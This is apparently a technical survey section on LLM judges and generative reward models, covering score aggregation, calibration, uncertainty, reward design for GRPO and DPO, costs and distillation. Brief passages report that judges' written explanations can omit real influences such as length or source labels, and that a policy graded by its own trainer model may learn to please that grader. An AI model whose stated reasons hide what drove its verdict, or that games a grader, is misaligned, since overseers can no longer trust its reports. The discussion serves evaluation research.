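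Judges' internal activations also contain information that their verdicts don't reflect. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 judges on comparisons in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts agreed with human labels 45.6% of the time, while classifiers trained on the judges' activations reached 84.6%, or 68.6% with the influence of length and other surface features removed. Editing activations midway through the network could change the verdict, and Mukherjee and Sitaram located pathways that carried position and length bias. They note that these results don't prove a judge used the information the classifiers found, but the results do show that length can sway a verdict through a pathway that a written explanation need not mention.

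Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested for such hidden influences by changing only the labels that named each summary's source. Judges compared pairs of news-style summaries, one from a language model and one from an older extraction program, with labels that were absent, correct, swapped or replaced with meaningless badges. Both rankings and explanations shifted with the labels. Making the judge write notes with quoted evidence, and then score from those notes alone, markedly reduced the effect. Changing a single detail could also test the reasons in the advertisement example. If the missing name really counted against response A, adding "Tips" to its ads should weaken the judge's preference for B.

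The trace can still matter when a model decides early. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied fact-checking with diffusion models, which fill in the words of a text in any order. The models settled on a verdict early, but their verdicts depended strongly on the quality of the justification. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict in advance, 44% of the justifications contradicted it and supported the correct answer. Ordinary language models write from left to right, so this percentage may not apply to them.

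*RFEval* (2026) acknowledges that no test can fully separate reasoning that produced an answer from reasoning made up afterwards. Developers can still measure whether the verdict changes when the trace does, and train for that. Somov and colleagues made verdicts substantially more responsive to such changes by training models to prefer answers that followed the edited rubric or checklist. *CRoS* (2026) examined a cruder approach, which rewarded answers for changing when part of the reasoning was cut off. This backfired because an answer that is partly a guess changes easily whichever part is missing, so models learned to write shorter traces with less useful information.

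## Reading a score out of the distribution, and what its spread means

Policy training needs one number for each response or comparison, but a generative reward model produces a distribution over traces and verdicts, so developers have to choose how to summarise it. The choice affects accuracy and compute, and it determines whether the reward reflects any uncertainty. If the reward records only the winner, a comparison that A wins in 55% of runs counts the same as one that A wins in 99%.

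### Ways to get a number

In the tides example, the correct explanation, A, wins with marginal probability 0.63. Its probability of winning is 0.9 after a trace that checks the facts, 0.6 after one that weighs both qualities, and 0.2 after one about readability. The table shows the results of five methods on this example.

| Method | What developers compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | The verdict after one trace made of the likeliest tokens | A every time, if that trace checks the facts |
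| Verdict-token probability | The probability of A after one trace | 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2, depending on the trace |
| Majority vote | The most common verdict in five sampled judgments | A 73% of the time |
| Vote share | The share of five sampled judgments that choose A | 0.63 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22 |
| Averaged token probability | The mean probability of A over five sampled traces | 0.63 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 |

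A majority of five picks A when at least three of the samples do:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.63^k\,0.37^{5-k}=0.73$$

With 25 samples, the figure rises to about 91%. Voting moves the result towards whichever verdict has the higher marginal probability, right or wrong. When the correct explanation comes second, its marginal probability is 0.45, and a majority of five picks it only 41% of the time. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that in practice extra votes helped less and less, because they averaged out the randomness but not the judge's consistent errors. The paper suggests three to five votes as a starting range.

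Averaging token probabilities gets more out of the same five traces. Count verdict A as 1 and verdict B as 0, and let $p_z$ be the probability of A after trace $z$. The variance of one sampled verdict then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(v)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[p_z(1-p_z)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_z(p_z)=0.141+0.092=0.233$$

The 0.141 comes from drawing a verdict at random after the trace, and reading the verdict token's probability instead removes it. The average of five probabilities is therefore about as precise as the average of 13 votes, and it favours A about 80% of the time (counting exact ties as half). This advantage disappears when the trace has settled the verdict. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that verdict probabilities were sharply peaked after a trace and that weighting judgments by their likelihood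 added little, so they counted votes.

A model that writes scores offers more choices. Suppose response C always gets a 7, while response D gets a 9 in 80% of runs and a 1 in the other 20%, when the trace notices a possible error. D has the higher mode, 9 against 7, and the higher mean, 7.4 against 7. A risk-averse summary lowers a score when there is a chance of a bad result, for example by subtracting the lower semideviation, which measures spread below the mean $\mu$:

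$$\mu-\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\mu-s,\,0)^2\big]}$$

This gives 7 for C and 4.5 for D, so C wins. Whether that is the better choice depends on how often the low scores are right.

### The mean against the mode

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares such summaries across judges and benchmarks. The mean beat the mode in 92 of 120 cases, and risk-averse summaries often improved results further. Ties are one likely reason for the mean's advantage, as they were for the ordinal probabilistic reward model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports tie rates of 24.8% for scores from GPT-5.2 and 59.7% for scores from Claude Sonnet 4.

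The study also found that writing a trace narrowed the spread of the judgment, and that judges did better without one in 30 of 40 cases. However, the team decoded one greedy trace and then read the verdict probabilities after it, which measures $p(v\mid x,y,z)$ for a single $z$, not the marginal. In the tides example, the spread is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ after a fact-checking trace, compared with 0.233 over all traces. The narrowing may therefore only mean that the variation now lies between traces. Wang, Zhang and Choi list the lack of aggregation over many traces as a limitation.

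The experiments date from early 2025 and used models such as GPT-4o, which newer ones have since replaced, but the mean's advantage has held up in later work. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared the two summaries on scores from small judges, including recent ones such as Qwen3.5-9B, and the mean correlated better with human ratings in most runs.

The result on traces seems more specific to its setting. A judge trained to reason can benefit from reasoning, as Guo and colleagues' Reward Reasoning Model did on reasoning questions but not on hard chat questions. For prompted judges, newer tests show a small effect that varies with the format. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), asking the judge to explain its judgments changed its agreement with the majority of human annotators from 0.80 to 0.78 on binary labels and from 0.38 to 0.39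 on a rating scale.

### Repeated sampling in DeepSeek-GRM

Liu, Wang and colleagues designed DeepSeek-GRM to improve as it takes more samples. For each prompt and set of responses, the model first writes principles, which are criteria chosen for that input. It then critiques each response against them in writing and scores it from 1 to 10. The model can write new principles as well as new critiques in each sample, so repeated samples may assess different aspects of the responses.

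The training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning, has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model on sampled judgments that give the highest score to the response labeled best, and drops inputs that the model judges correctly every time. Some samples come from prompts that reveal the best response, as in STaR's rationalization. The model tended to take shortcuts in these hinted critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. The second stage is GRPO with an outcome reward of +1 for a correct judgment and −1 for an incorrect one. The model writes its principles as part of the output, so reinforcement learning changes them too. A version trained without principles averaged 67.5% on four benchmarks, compared with 69.9% for the full model.

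To combine $k$ samples, developers add up each response's scores:

$$S(y_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

The paper calls this voting, but the total is $k$ times the average score, so it estimates the mean of the marginal score distribution rather than its mode. If one response gets 7, 8 and 7 and another gets 7, 7 and 6, the totals are 22 and 20, although a majority vote would give both a 7. With 32 samples, totals range from 32 to 320, so ties are far less common.

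Summing the samples gives poor ones the same weight as good ones. The team therefore trained a meta reward model, a scalar model that reads a judgment and predicts whether it is correct. The model ranks the samples, and only the top half counts towards the total. The accuracy figures below are averages over the same four benchmarks.

| Judgments per input | All samples added up | Better half, chosen by the meta reward model |
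|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 69.9% | |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Going from one judgment to 32 gained 1.1 points without the filter and 2.9 with it. Most of the improvement came from the first eight samples, so the last 24 add little for the compute they use. Developers who need a reward for every response in training may find them impractical unless they train a faster model to predict the combined result.

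The filter also changes what the samples estimate. The unfiltered average approaches the model's marginal as samples accumulate, but filtering gives more weight to traces that the meta reward model rates highly. If a filter removed every readability trace in the tides example, the probability of A would rise from 0.63 to $(0.45+0.12)/0.7=0.81$. Filtering improves the verdict when the filter is right, but the resulting spread no longer describes the generative model's own uncertainty.

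### Margins and ties

A majority vote treats a 5–4 split and a 9–0 split the same. Dadkhahi and colleagues keep the margin and treat ties as a separate outcome. Their judge compares two responses $n$ times, half the time in each order, and produces $c_A$ votes for A, $c_B$ for B and $c_0$ ties. Two features summarise the counts:

$$s=\tfrac12\log\frac{c_A+1}{c_B+1},\qquad t=\log\frac{c_0+1}{n+1}$$

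The feature $s$ measures the margin, and $t$ rises with the share of ties. An extension of Bradley-Terry by Davidson turns them into three probabilities:

$$p(A)=\frac{e^{u}}{Z},\quad p(B)=\frac{e^{-u}}{Z},\quad p(\text{tie})=\frac{e^{\eta}}{Z},\qquad u=\beta s,\quad \eta=\eta_0+\gamma t$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The team fits the numbers $\beta$, $\eta_0$ and $\gamma$ on a small set of labeled comparisons. If a tie is ruled out and $\beta=1$, a 5–4 split gives A a probability of 0.55 and a 9–0 split gives it 0.91. If the judge is often unanimous and wrong, the fitted $\beta$ will be lower. With $\beta=0.5$, the 9–0 split gives only 0.76.

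The method then picks the answer with the lowest expected error, counting a reversed preference as 2 and a mistaken tie as 1. This means it names a winner only when that winner's probability exceeds one half. If A has probability 0.45, B 0.20 and a tie 0.35, the method returns a tie, even though A is the most probable outcome. Dadkhahi and colleagues report that the method had lower error and higher pairwise accuracy than standard ways of combining samples on machine translation and RewardBench 2. Judged against a consensus of human raters, it did as well as or better than individual raters.

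Fitting matters because a raw vote count reflects the wording of the prompt as well as the quality of the responses. On translation pairs that people had rated as ties, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "tie" 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% of the time under three slightly different prompts. Without a tie option, the model favored the first translation more strongly on such pairs, choosing it 385 times and the second 287 times, compared with 220 and 199 when it could answer "tie".

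Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, keep information that whole-number scores and forced verdicts throw away, without training or fitting anything. To score one response, the judge uses a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of five, and the method takes the mean over the probabilities of the possible scores. (The formula in the paper exponentiates these probabilities directly. Taken literally, a response certain to get 90 out of 100 would score 51 and one certain to get 10 would score 50. The text describes a conversion to logits, which avoids this.)

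TrustJudge compares two responses by adding each verdict's probabilities across both presentation orders. Suppose A wins with probability 0.55 in one order and 0.40 in the other, B wins with 0.30 and 0.45, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The usual procedure takes the most probable verdict in each order, A and then B, and records a tie because they disagree. TrustJudge picks A because the sums are 0.95 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.30 for a tie.

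With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as judge, conflicts between scores and pairwise verdicts fell from 23.32% to 14.89%, and violations of transitivity fell from 15.22% to 4.40%. But both measures are sensitive to ties. Two responses with equal scores count as a conflict whenever the pairwise verdict names a winner, and most of the transitivity violations involved ties rather than true cycles. Breaking ties at random would also remove some of these conflicts, so accuracy is the better test. The share of pairwise verdicts that exactly matched the reference rose by 1.19 to 6.85 percentage points, depending on the judge's size, which suggests that using the probabilities breaks ties better than chance.

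### Combining several judges

A distribution can also average over models. *JudgeMoE* collects score distributions from six judges with 7 to 12 billion parameters and combines them before computing a score. A small network, the gate, reads the distributions and assigns judge $j$ a weight $\alpha_j$ for each example. The combined probability of score $s_k$ is a weighted geometric mean, sharpened by a temperature $T$ of 0.7:

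$$q_k\propto\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_j\alpha_j\log p_k^{(j)}\right)$$

The final score is the mean of this distribution. The geometric mean gives a score high probability only if every judge with much weight supports it, so each of these judges can nearly veto a score. Suppose two equally weighted judges consider only the scores 2 and 4, and assign probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01 to a score of 4. An ordinary average would give that score a probability of 0.31. The geometric mean gives it 0.11, and sharpening lowers this to 0.05.

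The weights made a large difference. On ten combinations of dataset and score range, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.304 with equal weights and 0.383 with the gate's weights. The best single judge for each combination averaged 0.341, better than pooling with equal weights. JudgeMoE's lead over the best judge was inconclusive on these ten. Over 16 combinations, the lead averaged 0.039 and JudgeMoE did better in 12, but many of those combinations share examples. This comparison is demanding because developers don't know in advance which judge will do best on a new dataset, though the gate needs human ratings to train on.

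The same study tested five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100. Each range performed best in at least one of 30 combinations of dataset and model, which casts doubt on general advice to use a finer scale, including TrustJudge's.

When labels are unavailable, agreement between models can serve as a sign of reliability. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses three or four models from different families to choose answers to reasoning problems, and measures confidence by the share that agree. The panel selected answers better than trained reward models did. But on parts of a difficult science benchmark, the models shared a misconception and unanimously chose wrong answers. This risk is greater when sampling one model many times, since all the samples come from the same training.

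### Three sources of spread

If a judge chooses A in 63% of its runs, the 37% that go the other way can reflect different things:

- Sampling noise is the difference between the share of votes in a few runs and the true marginal. It shrinks with more samples.
- The model's uncertainty is its ignorance about which response is better, or about how people would judge them. More samples measure it more precisely but don't reduce it. Better training, more evidence or human labels can.
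- Human disagreement is a property of the people. If 37% of them really prefer B, no amount of sampling or labeling will change that.

Sampling noise is the simplest to handle, because the standard deviation of a vote share $p$ over $n$ samples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 93 samples at $p=0.63$ but only 19 at $p=0.95$, so developers can save work by sampling more where verdicts vary. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) estimates each item's variance as samples arrive and draws more for the items that vary most. This roughly halved evaluation time compared with sampling all items equally.

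Separating the model's ignorance from human disagreement takes human labels. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, treats the judge's predicted distribution of human votes as a prior belief worth a certain number of labels, and updates it with the real labels available. Let $p$ be the true distribution of votes, $m$ the current estimate of it and $y^{\text{new}}$ one more person's label. The entropy $H$, a measure of spread, splits into two terms:

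$$H(m)=\mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]+I\big(y^{\text{new}};p\big)$$

The expected entropy of $p$ measures disagreement between people. The mutual information $I$ measures ignorance about $p$, because it is the amount one more label would reveal about $p$. Suppose two comparisons both have a 50–50 estimate, one based on evidence worth two labels and the other on evidence worth 200. The total entropy is 0.693 in both cases, so the prediction alone can't distinguish them. Ignorance accounts for 0.193 of that total with two labels, but only 0.002 with 200.

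Lail tested the method on 500 weighted three-sided dice, for which the right answer is known exactly. GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 OpenAI model, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Across the whole set, the estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the die's true randomness. The estimate of randomness had a correlation of −0.12 with the error and 0.45 with the true randomness. As the method was given more rolls of each die, up to ten, estimated ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while estimated randomness hardly changed.

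The model's stated confidence was useless for this purpose. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and the prediction error was 0.53, but only 15 when the description was nearly complete and the error was 0.007.

Results on human data were less decisive. ChaosNLI has 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 people for whether one sentence follows from the other. Further labeling of the 10% of items with the most estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for the 10% with the highest total entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed almost as much, 14.3, and needs no model. The method's estimate of the judge's trustworthiness was about the same for every item, so the ranking by ignorance mostly depended on how many labels each item already had.

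### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among all the comparisons on which it gives its verdict a probability of 0.7, the verdict should match the label 70% of the time:

$$P\big(v=v^*\mid \hat p=c\big)=c\quad\text{for every } c$$

where $\hat p$ is the probability the judge gives to its verdict. This is a statement about averages, and a judge can satisfy it without knowing anything about individual comparisons. Suppose people agree unanimously on 40 of 100 comparisons and split evenly on the other 60. A judge that always picks the unanimous choice where there is one, and reports 0.7 every time, will match a randomly chosen person's label on 70% of comparisons. It is perfectly calibrated, yet its probability is wrong for all 100, since the correct values are 1 and 0.5.

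A stricter test compares the judge with several people on the same item. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) defines the human judgment distribution as the share of annotators who chose each rating:

$$P_H(k\mid x,y)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{\text{annotator } j \text{ chose } k\}$$

This share is noisy when there are few annotators. If the true split is 70–30, three annotators will all agree 37% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which is enough to test average calibration but not this stricter kind.

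Even average calibration is hard to get from a judge's text. On ChaosNLI, Lail's judge stated an average confidence above 90, but the vote distributions it predicted differed from the real ones by three times as much as annotator sampling error would explain. One alternative is to sample the judge repeatedly. Another is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the judge's internal activations and predicts whether the verdict is right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained such probes to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For reasoning judges, the probes gave better-calibrated estimates than either stated confidence or repeated sampling, with about a tenth of the computation.

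*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) compares a probe with the probability of the "Yes" token in a model's check of its own mathematics answers. The test was which would catch more errors if a person could review only 5% of the answers. The probe caught more in all six settings, with a median gain of 7.4 percentage points. The verdict token's probability is still a much stronger signal than a sampled "Yes" or "No", which leaves most answers tied.

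The two papers differ on how far probes generalise. *Calibrating LLM Judges* reports strong results on unseen benchmarks, while Gulati and Wunder found that every probe ranked errors less well when trained on one mathematics dataset and used on the other. Their two datasets also came with different numerical precision and answer lengths, so the change of subject may not be the only cause. Developers who use a probe to find doubtful rewards should check it again whenever the policy or the data changes.

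Better calibration need not change which response ranks first, but it matters when developers discard comparisons below a confidence threshold.

### The spread of human votes

Judges and people tend to find the same items difficult. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human coders on texts from published studies. Where the human coding was more reliable, the models agreed with a held-out coder about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on texts that divided the other coders. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because if people split 70–30, a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a randomly chosen person only 70% of the time.

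Five people labeled each turn in the conversational data from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*. The judge matched the winning label on a rating scale 34% of the time when two of the five had chosen it, and 38% when three or four had. The figures for binary labels were 75.5% and 80%. These increases of four or five points are small given that agreement among the people rose from 0.47 to 0.69, although the paper describes the judge's performance as heavily correlated with human agreement.

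Judges err more on divisive items, but the evidence that their distributions also widen on those items is weaker. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the spread of GPT-4o's judgments with the spread of human votes on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.27. They measured the spread of a single judgment. The spread of the marginal over many traces might correlate better with the human votes, but they didn't test it. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared the distributions of human and model judgments of emotion and found that the models captured the labels but not the uncertainty.

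Whether a judge is right to answer "tie" depends on whether people have a clear preference. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges often answered "tie" on pairs for which people had no clear preference, and these ties were well calibrated. But they also did so on pairs for which people agreed on a winner, which threw away information. Without human labels, we can't use the share of ties in a judge's output to tell these cases apart.

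Training is a more direct way to make the spread meaningful. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* fits the judge's distribution to the human one by minimising the KL divergence between them, and adds a cross-entropy loss for stability. *Human-Residual Steering* edits the judge's internal activations, rather than its weights, to move its ratings towards the human distribution. Both methods use several people's ratings of the same item, which are scarce. If people split 70–30 on an item, a judge that samples its verdicts from the human distribution matches a randomly chosen person only 58% of the time, while a judge that always gives the majority verdict matches 70% of the time. Later training with an outcome reward would therefore tend to remove the spread.

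## Turning judgments into rewards for training a policy

GRPO needs a reward for every response, but a pairwise judge gives only the probability that one response beats another. Developers can convert that probability into a reward, count a response's wins against several other responses, or train on the judged pairs directly. The choice determines how much the judge's confidence affects the policy and how many judgments each update requires.

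### The log-odds reward

Take a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt, such as a human-written answer or a sample from the starting policy, and let $p$ be the probability that $y$ beats it. In the Bradley-Terry model, $p=\sigma(\Delta)$ with $\Delta=r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})$. It follows that $p/(1-p)=e^{\Delta}$, and taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

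Mahan and colleagues propose using $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ as the reward, where $p$ is a generative judge's probability of preferring the response to a reference. A response that ties with the reference gets 0, a preference of 0.63 gives 0.53, and one of 0.9 gives 2.20. If the judge followed Bradley-Terry exactly, the choice of reference wouldn't matter, because it would shift the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount, and GRPO removes that shift by subtracting the group's mean. A generative judge's preferences may not fit a single scale, so changing the reference can change which of two responses gets the higher reward.

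The log-odds reward has no upper limit. A preference probability $p$ of 0.99 gives a reward of 4.60, and 0.999 gives 6.91. The slope is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at 0.5 and 101 at 0.99, so a small error in an extreme probability becomes a large error in the reward. If developers estimate $p$ from votes, a unanimous result gives an infinite reward. Adding half a vote to each side keeps the reward finite but makes it depend on the number of samples. Five votes out of five then give 2.40, while 32 out of 32 give 4.17.

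One extreme log-odds reward can also shrink the differences between the other responses in its group. Suppose four responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.999. The log-odds rewards give GRPO advantages of −0.72, −0.58, −0.42 and +1.72, so the first three are close together. Using the probabilities themselves as rewards separates them more, with advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0.00 and +1.60. Clipping the probabilities, for example to between 0.05 and 0.95, also helps by keeping the log-odds within ±2.94.

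A judge's probabilities are often extreme after a reasoning trace. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained a pointwise judge whose final-token probability was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases and above 0.9 in 46.0%. Averaging over traces moderates these values, provided that developers average before taking the log-odds. In the tides example, averaging first gives 0.53, while taking the log-odds first gives 0.76 because confident traces count for more.

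### Wins within a group

A group of responses can also serve as its own set of opponents. A response's win rate is the share of the others that it beats:

$$r(x,y_i)=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}[y_i\succ y_j]$$

A generative reward model that judges responses in pairs can compare every pair in a group and use each response's win rate as its reward. For eight responses, this takes 28 comparisons. The average win rate in a group is always one half, so the average reward stays flat however much the policy improves, and developers need a separate test to see progress.

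Wang and colleagues build their ranking-based reward from the same comparisons. Their judge can vote several times on each pair. If the majority verdicts form a cycle, the method accepts verdicts in order of vote margin, largest first, and drops any that contradict the ranking established by those already accepted. With votes of 8–0 for A over B, 7–1 for B over C and 5–3 for C over A, it drops the last verdict and ranks A, B, C. A response's reward is proportional to the number of responses ranked below it.

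The paper's claim that these rewards show how much better one response is than another is only partly true. When the comparisons give a consistent order, eight responses always have 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins, so GRPO assigns the same advantages every time: ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. Eight nearly identical responses get the same spread of advantages as eight that range from excellent to useless. Ranking therefore removes the outliers of the log-odds reward but exaggerates trivial differences. Averaging each response's win probabilities over its seven opponents would keep more of the margin between responses.

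A tournament needs fewer comparisons than judging every pair. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs eight responses at random, advances the winners and awards a point for each win. The champion gets three points, the runner-up two, the losing semifinalists one each and the other four nothing. This takes $4+2+1=7$ comparisons, but the scores depend partly on the random pairings. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best response has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best one in the first round and scoring nothing. The method therefore repeats the tournament with new pairings, adds up the points and rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1.

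Yang and colleagues tested this by training a policy to write research reports, with a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as judge. After one pass through the data, the policy scored 52.3 with three tournaments per group, which takes 21 comparisons, and 46.3 with either four tournaments or all 28 pairs. After the second pass, it scored 47.8 with three tournaments and 55.0 with four. A fourth tournament should make the reward more precise, so these swings probably reflect variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one run per setting. The same Qwen model also graded the final reports, which favours any policy that has learned to write what that model scores highly.

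*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of comparisons. One of the eight responses is chosen at random as a pivot, and the judge compares the other seven with it in both orders, for 14 comparisons. If the judge only picks winners and the pivot is the best response, the other seven all lose and appear equally bad. A judge that also scores each response avoids this problem.

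### Fixed opponents

Wang and colleagues' second method compares every response with a fixed set of anchor responses that a reference policy generates before training. The reward is proportional to the number of anchors beaten. For example, four responses might beat 8, 8, 7 and 1 of eight anchors. The reward therefore keeps some information about the size of the gaps between responses. The average reward can also rise as the policy improves. But once every response to a prompt beats every anchor, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

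In the main experiment, which used an 8-billion-parameter judge, the trained policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, was 35.8% with token probabilities as rewards, 38.7% with rankings within the group and 39.4% with anchors. To check whether extra computation explained the gain, the team gave the probability method as many judge queries as the ranking methods. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, averaged probabilities reached 30.1%, rankings 36.4% and anchors 35.8%. The paper concludes that the gain came from how the comparisons were combined. However, it could also come from the variety of opponents, since the probability method compares each response with a single reference and the ranking methods use seven or eight opponents. Averaging probabilities over the same opponents would have tested this.

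### Training on the pairs directly

In online DPO, the policy generates two responses, the judge picks one, and the DPO loss uses that choice as a preference label, so individual responses need no reward. Raychev and colleagues train their policies this way and contrast it with methods that turn rankings into rewards for GRPO.

In the DPO loss, let $h$ be the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, which is the quantity inside the logistic function. If the judge picks the first response with probability $p$, the average loss on the pair has the same form as GRAM's label-smoothed loss, with $1-p$ in place of $\epsilon$. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(h)=p$, so the target for $h$ is again the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For a preference of 0.63, this is again 0.53. The margin comes from the frequency of verdicts over many similar pairs, since a single sampled verdict contains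 none. This works only if developers sample the verdicts, because replacing each one with a majority vote over many traces pushes $p$ towards 0 or 1, and the target then grows without limit in magnitude.

### What the judging costs

The table counts the judge's work for one group of eight responses. The judge sees each pair in one order, except in the pivot method, where it sees both orders. The table assumes 750 tokens per trace, but some judges, such as Think-RM, write far more.

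| Source of the reward | Judge calls | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 8 forward passes | 0 |
| Online DPO on four separate pairs | 4 | 3,000 |
| One knockout tournament | 7 | 5,250 |
| Pointwise scores | 8 | 6,000 |
| Comparison with one reference | 8 | 6,000 |
| Pivot, in both orders | 14 | 10,500 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 15,750 |
| All pairs | 28 | 21,000 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 48,000 |

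Showing every pair in both orders doubles these figures, and taking eight votes per comparison multiplies them by eight, to 168,000 tokens for all pairs. If each response has 1,000 tokens, a pairwise judge also has to read 56,000 tokens of responses to compare all pairs, while a pointwise judge reads 8,000. *IRPM* (2026) gives this quadratic growth as the reason for training pointwise generative models.

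Wang and colleagues present anchors as needing less computation than comparing all pairs, but anchors reduce the number of judge calls only if there are fewer than half as many anchors as other responses in the group. For eight responses, that means at most three anchors, and the main experiments used eight. Even so, training took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 with all pairs, compared with 8.2 for a scalar model. One possible reason is that the judge can compare a response with the anchors as soon as it is finished, but can compare a pair only when both responses are finished. Using eight votes per comparison added only 1.2 hours to the anchor run, because eight copies of the judge ran in parallel with the policy's training.

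Yang and colleagues' training times also bear little relation to the number of calls. Pointwise scoring took 11.5 hours on average, while one tournament per group took 59.7, even though it uses one call fewer. Each further tournament added only three to five hours, and comparing all pairs took 88.6. Developers therefore have to time their own system to know how long training will take.

### Moving the judgment into a model that scores directly

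A trained judge can also teach another model to give its scores without writing the traces, which takes less compute. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this for generated images in *Z-Reward*. Their teacher, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, reads a prompt $x$ and an image $y$, writes a trace $z$ and produces a distribution over scores from 1 to 5. It separately judges match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility.

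The teacher's training combines GRPO with direct losses on the score distribution. The rewards depend on the scores' accuracy as well as their order. Suppose people gave two images 4.0 and 3.5, and the teacher's average scores are 4.2 and 3.2. The first score is 0.2 away from the human score, so its reward is $1-0.2/4=0.95$. The gap between the teacher's scores is 1.0 instead of 0.5, so the reward for the gap is $1-0.5/4=0.875$. A Bradley-Terry loss, by contrast, would keep falling as the gap widened.

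A 9-billion-parameter student then learns to predict the teacher's distribution without a trace, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_T(v\mid x,y,z)\,\|\,q_S(v\mid x,y)\big)\big]$$

where $q_T$ is the teacher's distribution and $q_S$ the student's. If the teacher writes several traces for the same image, the student distribution that minimises this loss is the average of the teacher's distributions. The student therefore aims at the marginal verdict distribution. A student of the judge in the tides example would learn to answer 0.63 immediately.

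The student agreed with human preferences on 88.6% of image pairs, compared with 89.6% for the teacher, and it generates one token per score. A 9-billion-parameter model trained to reason by the same method as the teacher generated about 750 tokens per score and reached only 84.0% agreement. Another model of that size, trained on human scores alone without traces, reached 74.6%. Training a small model to copy the larger model's conclusions worked better than training it to reason. All these figures come from the team's own test set.

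The student also allows a different kind of policy training, because its average score is a smooth function of the image. Developers can compute how each pixel should change to raise the score and pass that gradient back into the image generator. A sampled trace would block the gradient because it consists of discrete tokens. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, people judged the images better after this training more often than worse, by a margin of 41.3 percentage points. A language policy also writes discrete tokens, so it can't use the gradient in the same way, but it could still benefit from scores that take less compute.

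The student loses the explanation as well as the percentage point of accuracy. When it gives an odd score, there is no trace to read, and its distribution no longer shows whether the teacher's traces led to different scores or each left the score uncertain. Jin and colleagues also report that the direct losses occasionally weakened the link between the teacher's reasoning and its score, so even the teacher's traces may not explain what the student learned.

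### Generative reward models in large training runs

Shopee, an e-commerce company, used a generative reward model to train CompassMax-V3-Thinking, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), by the Shopee LLM Team, describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained like RM-R1, but with ties as a third possible verdict. The judge compares each response with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if the response is at least as good and 0 otherwise. The judge is used for open-ended tasks, while programs check answers in areas such as code and mathematics.

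The team chose this design because errors in a scalar model's scores can flip the sign of an advantage when a response is close to the group's average. The report says that the three-way verdict prevents this, but a wrong verdict can still do it. If all eight responses match the reference and the judge marks one of them as worse, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. On Shopee's own test, the judge agreed with GPT-4 84.3% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the scalar baseline. (The report calls this a gap of 9.4 points, but it is 10.2.)

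Judging took a small part of this run's time. Scoring each response as soon as it finished, instead of waiting for the whole batch, cut the time spent on the reward stage by about 85%. But the overall speed-up over the original system rose from 1.16 to 1.17 times, because generating responses of up to 32,000 tokens took most of the time.

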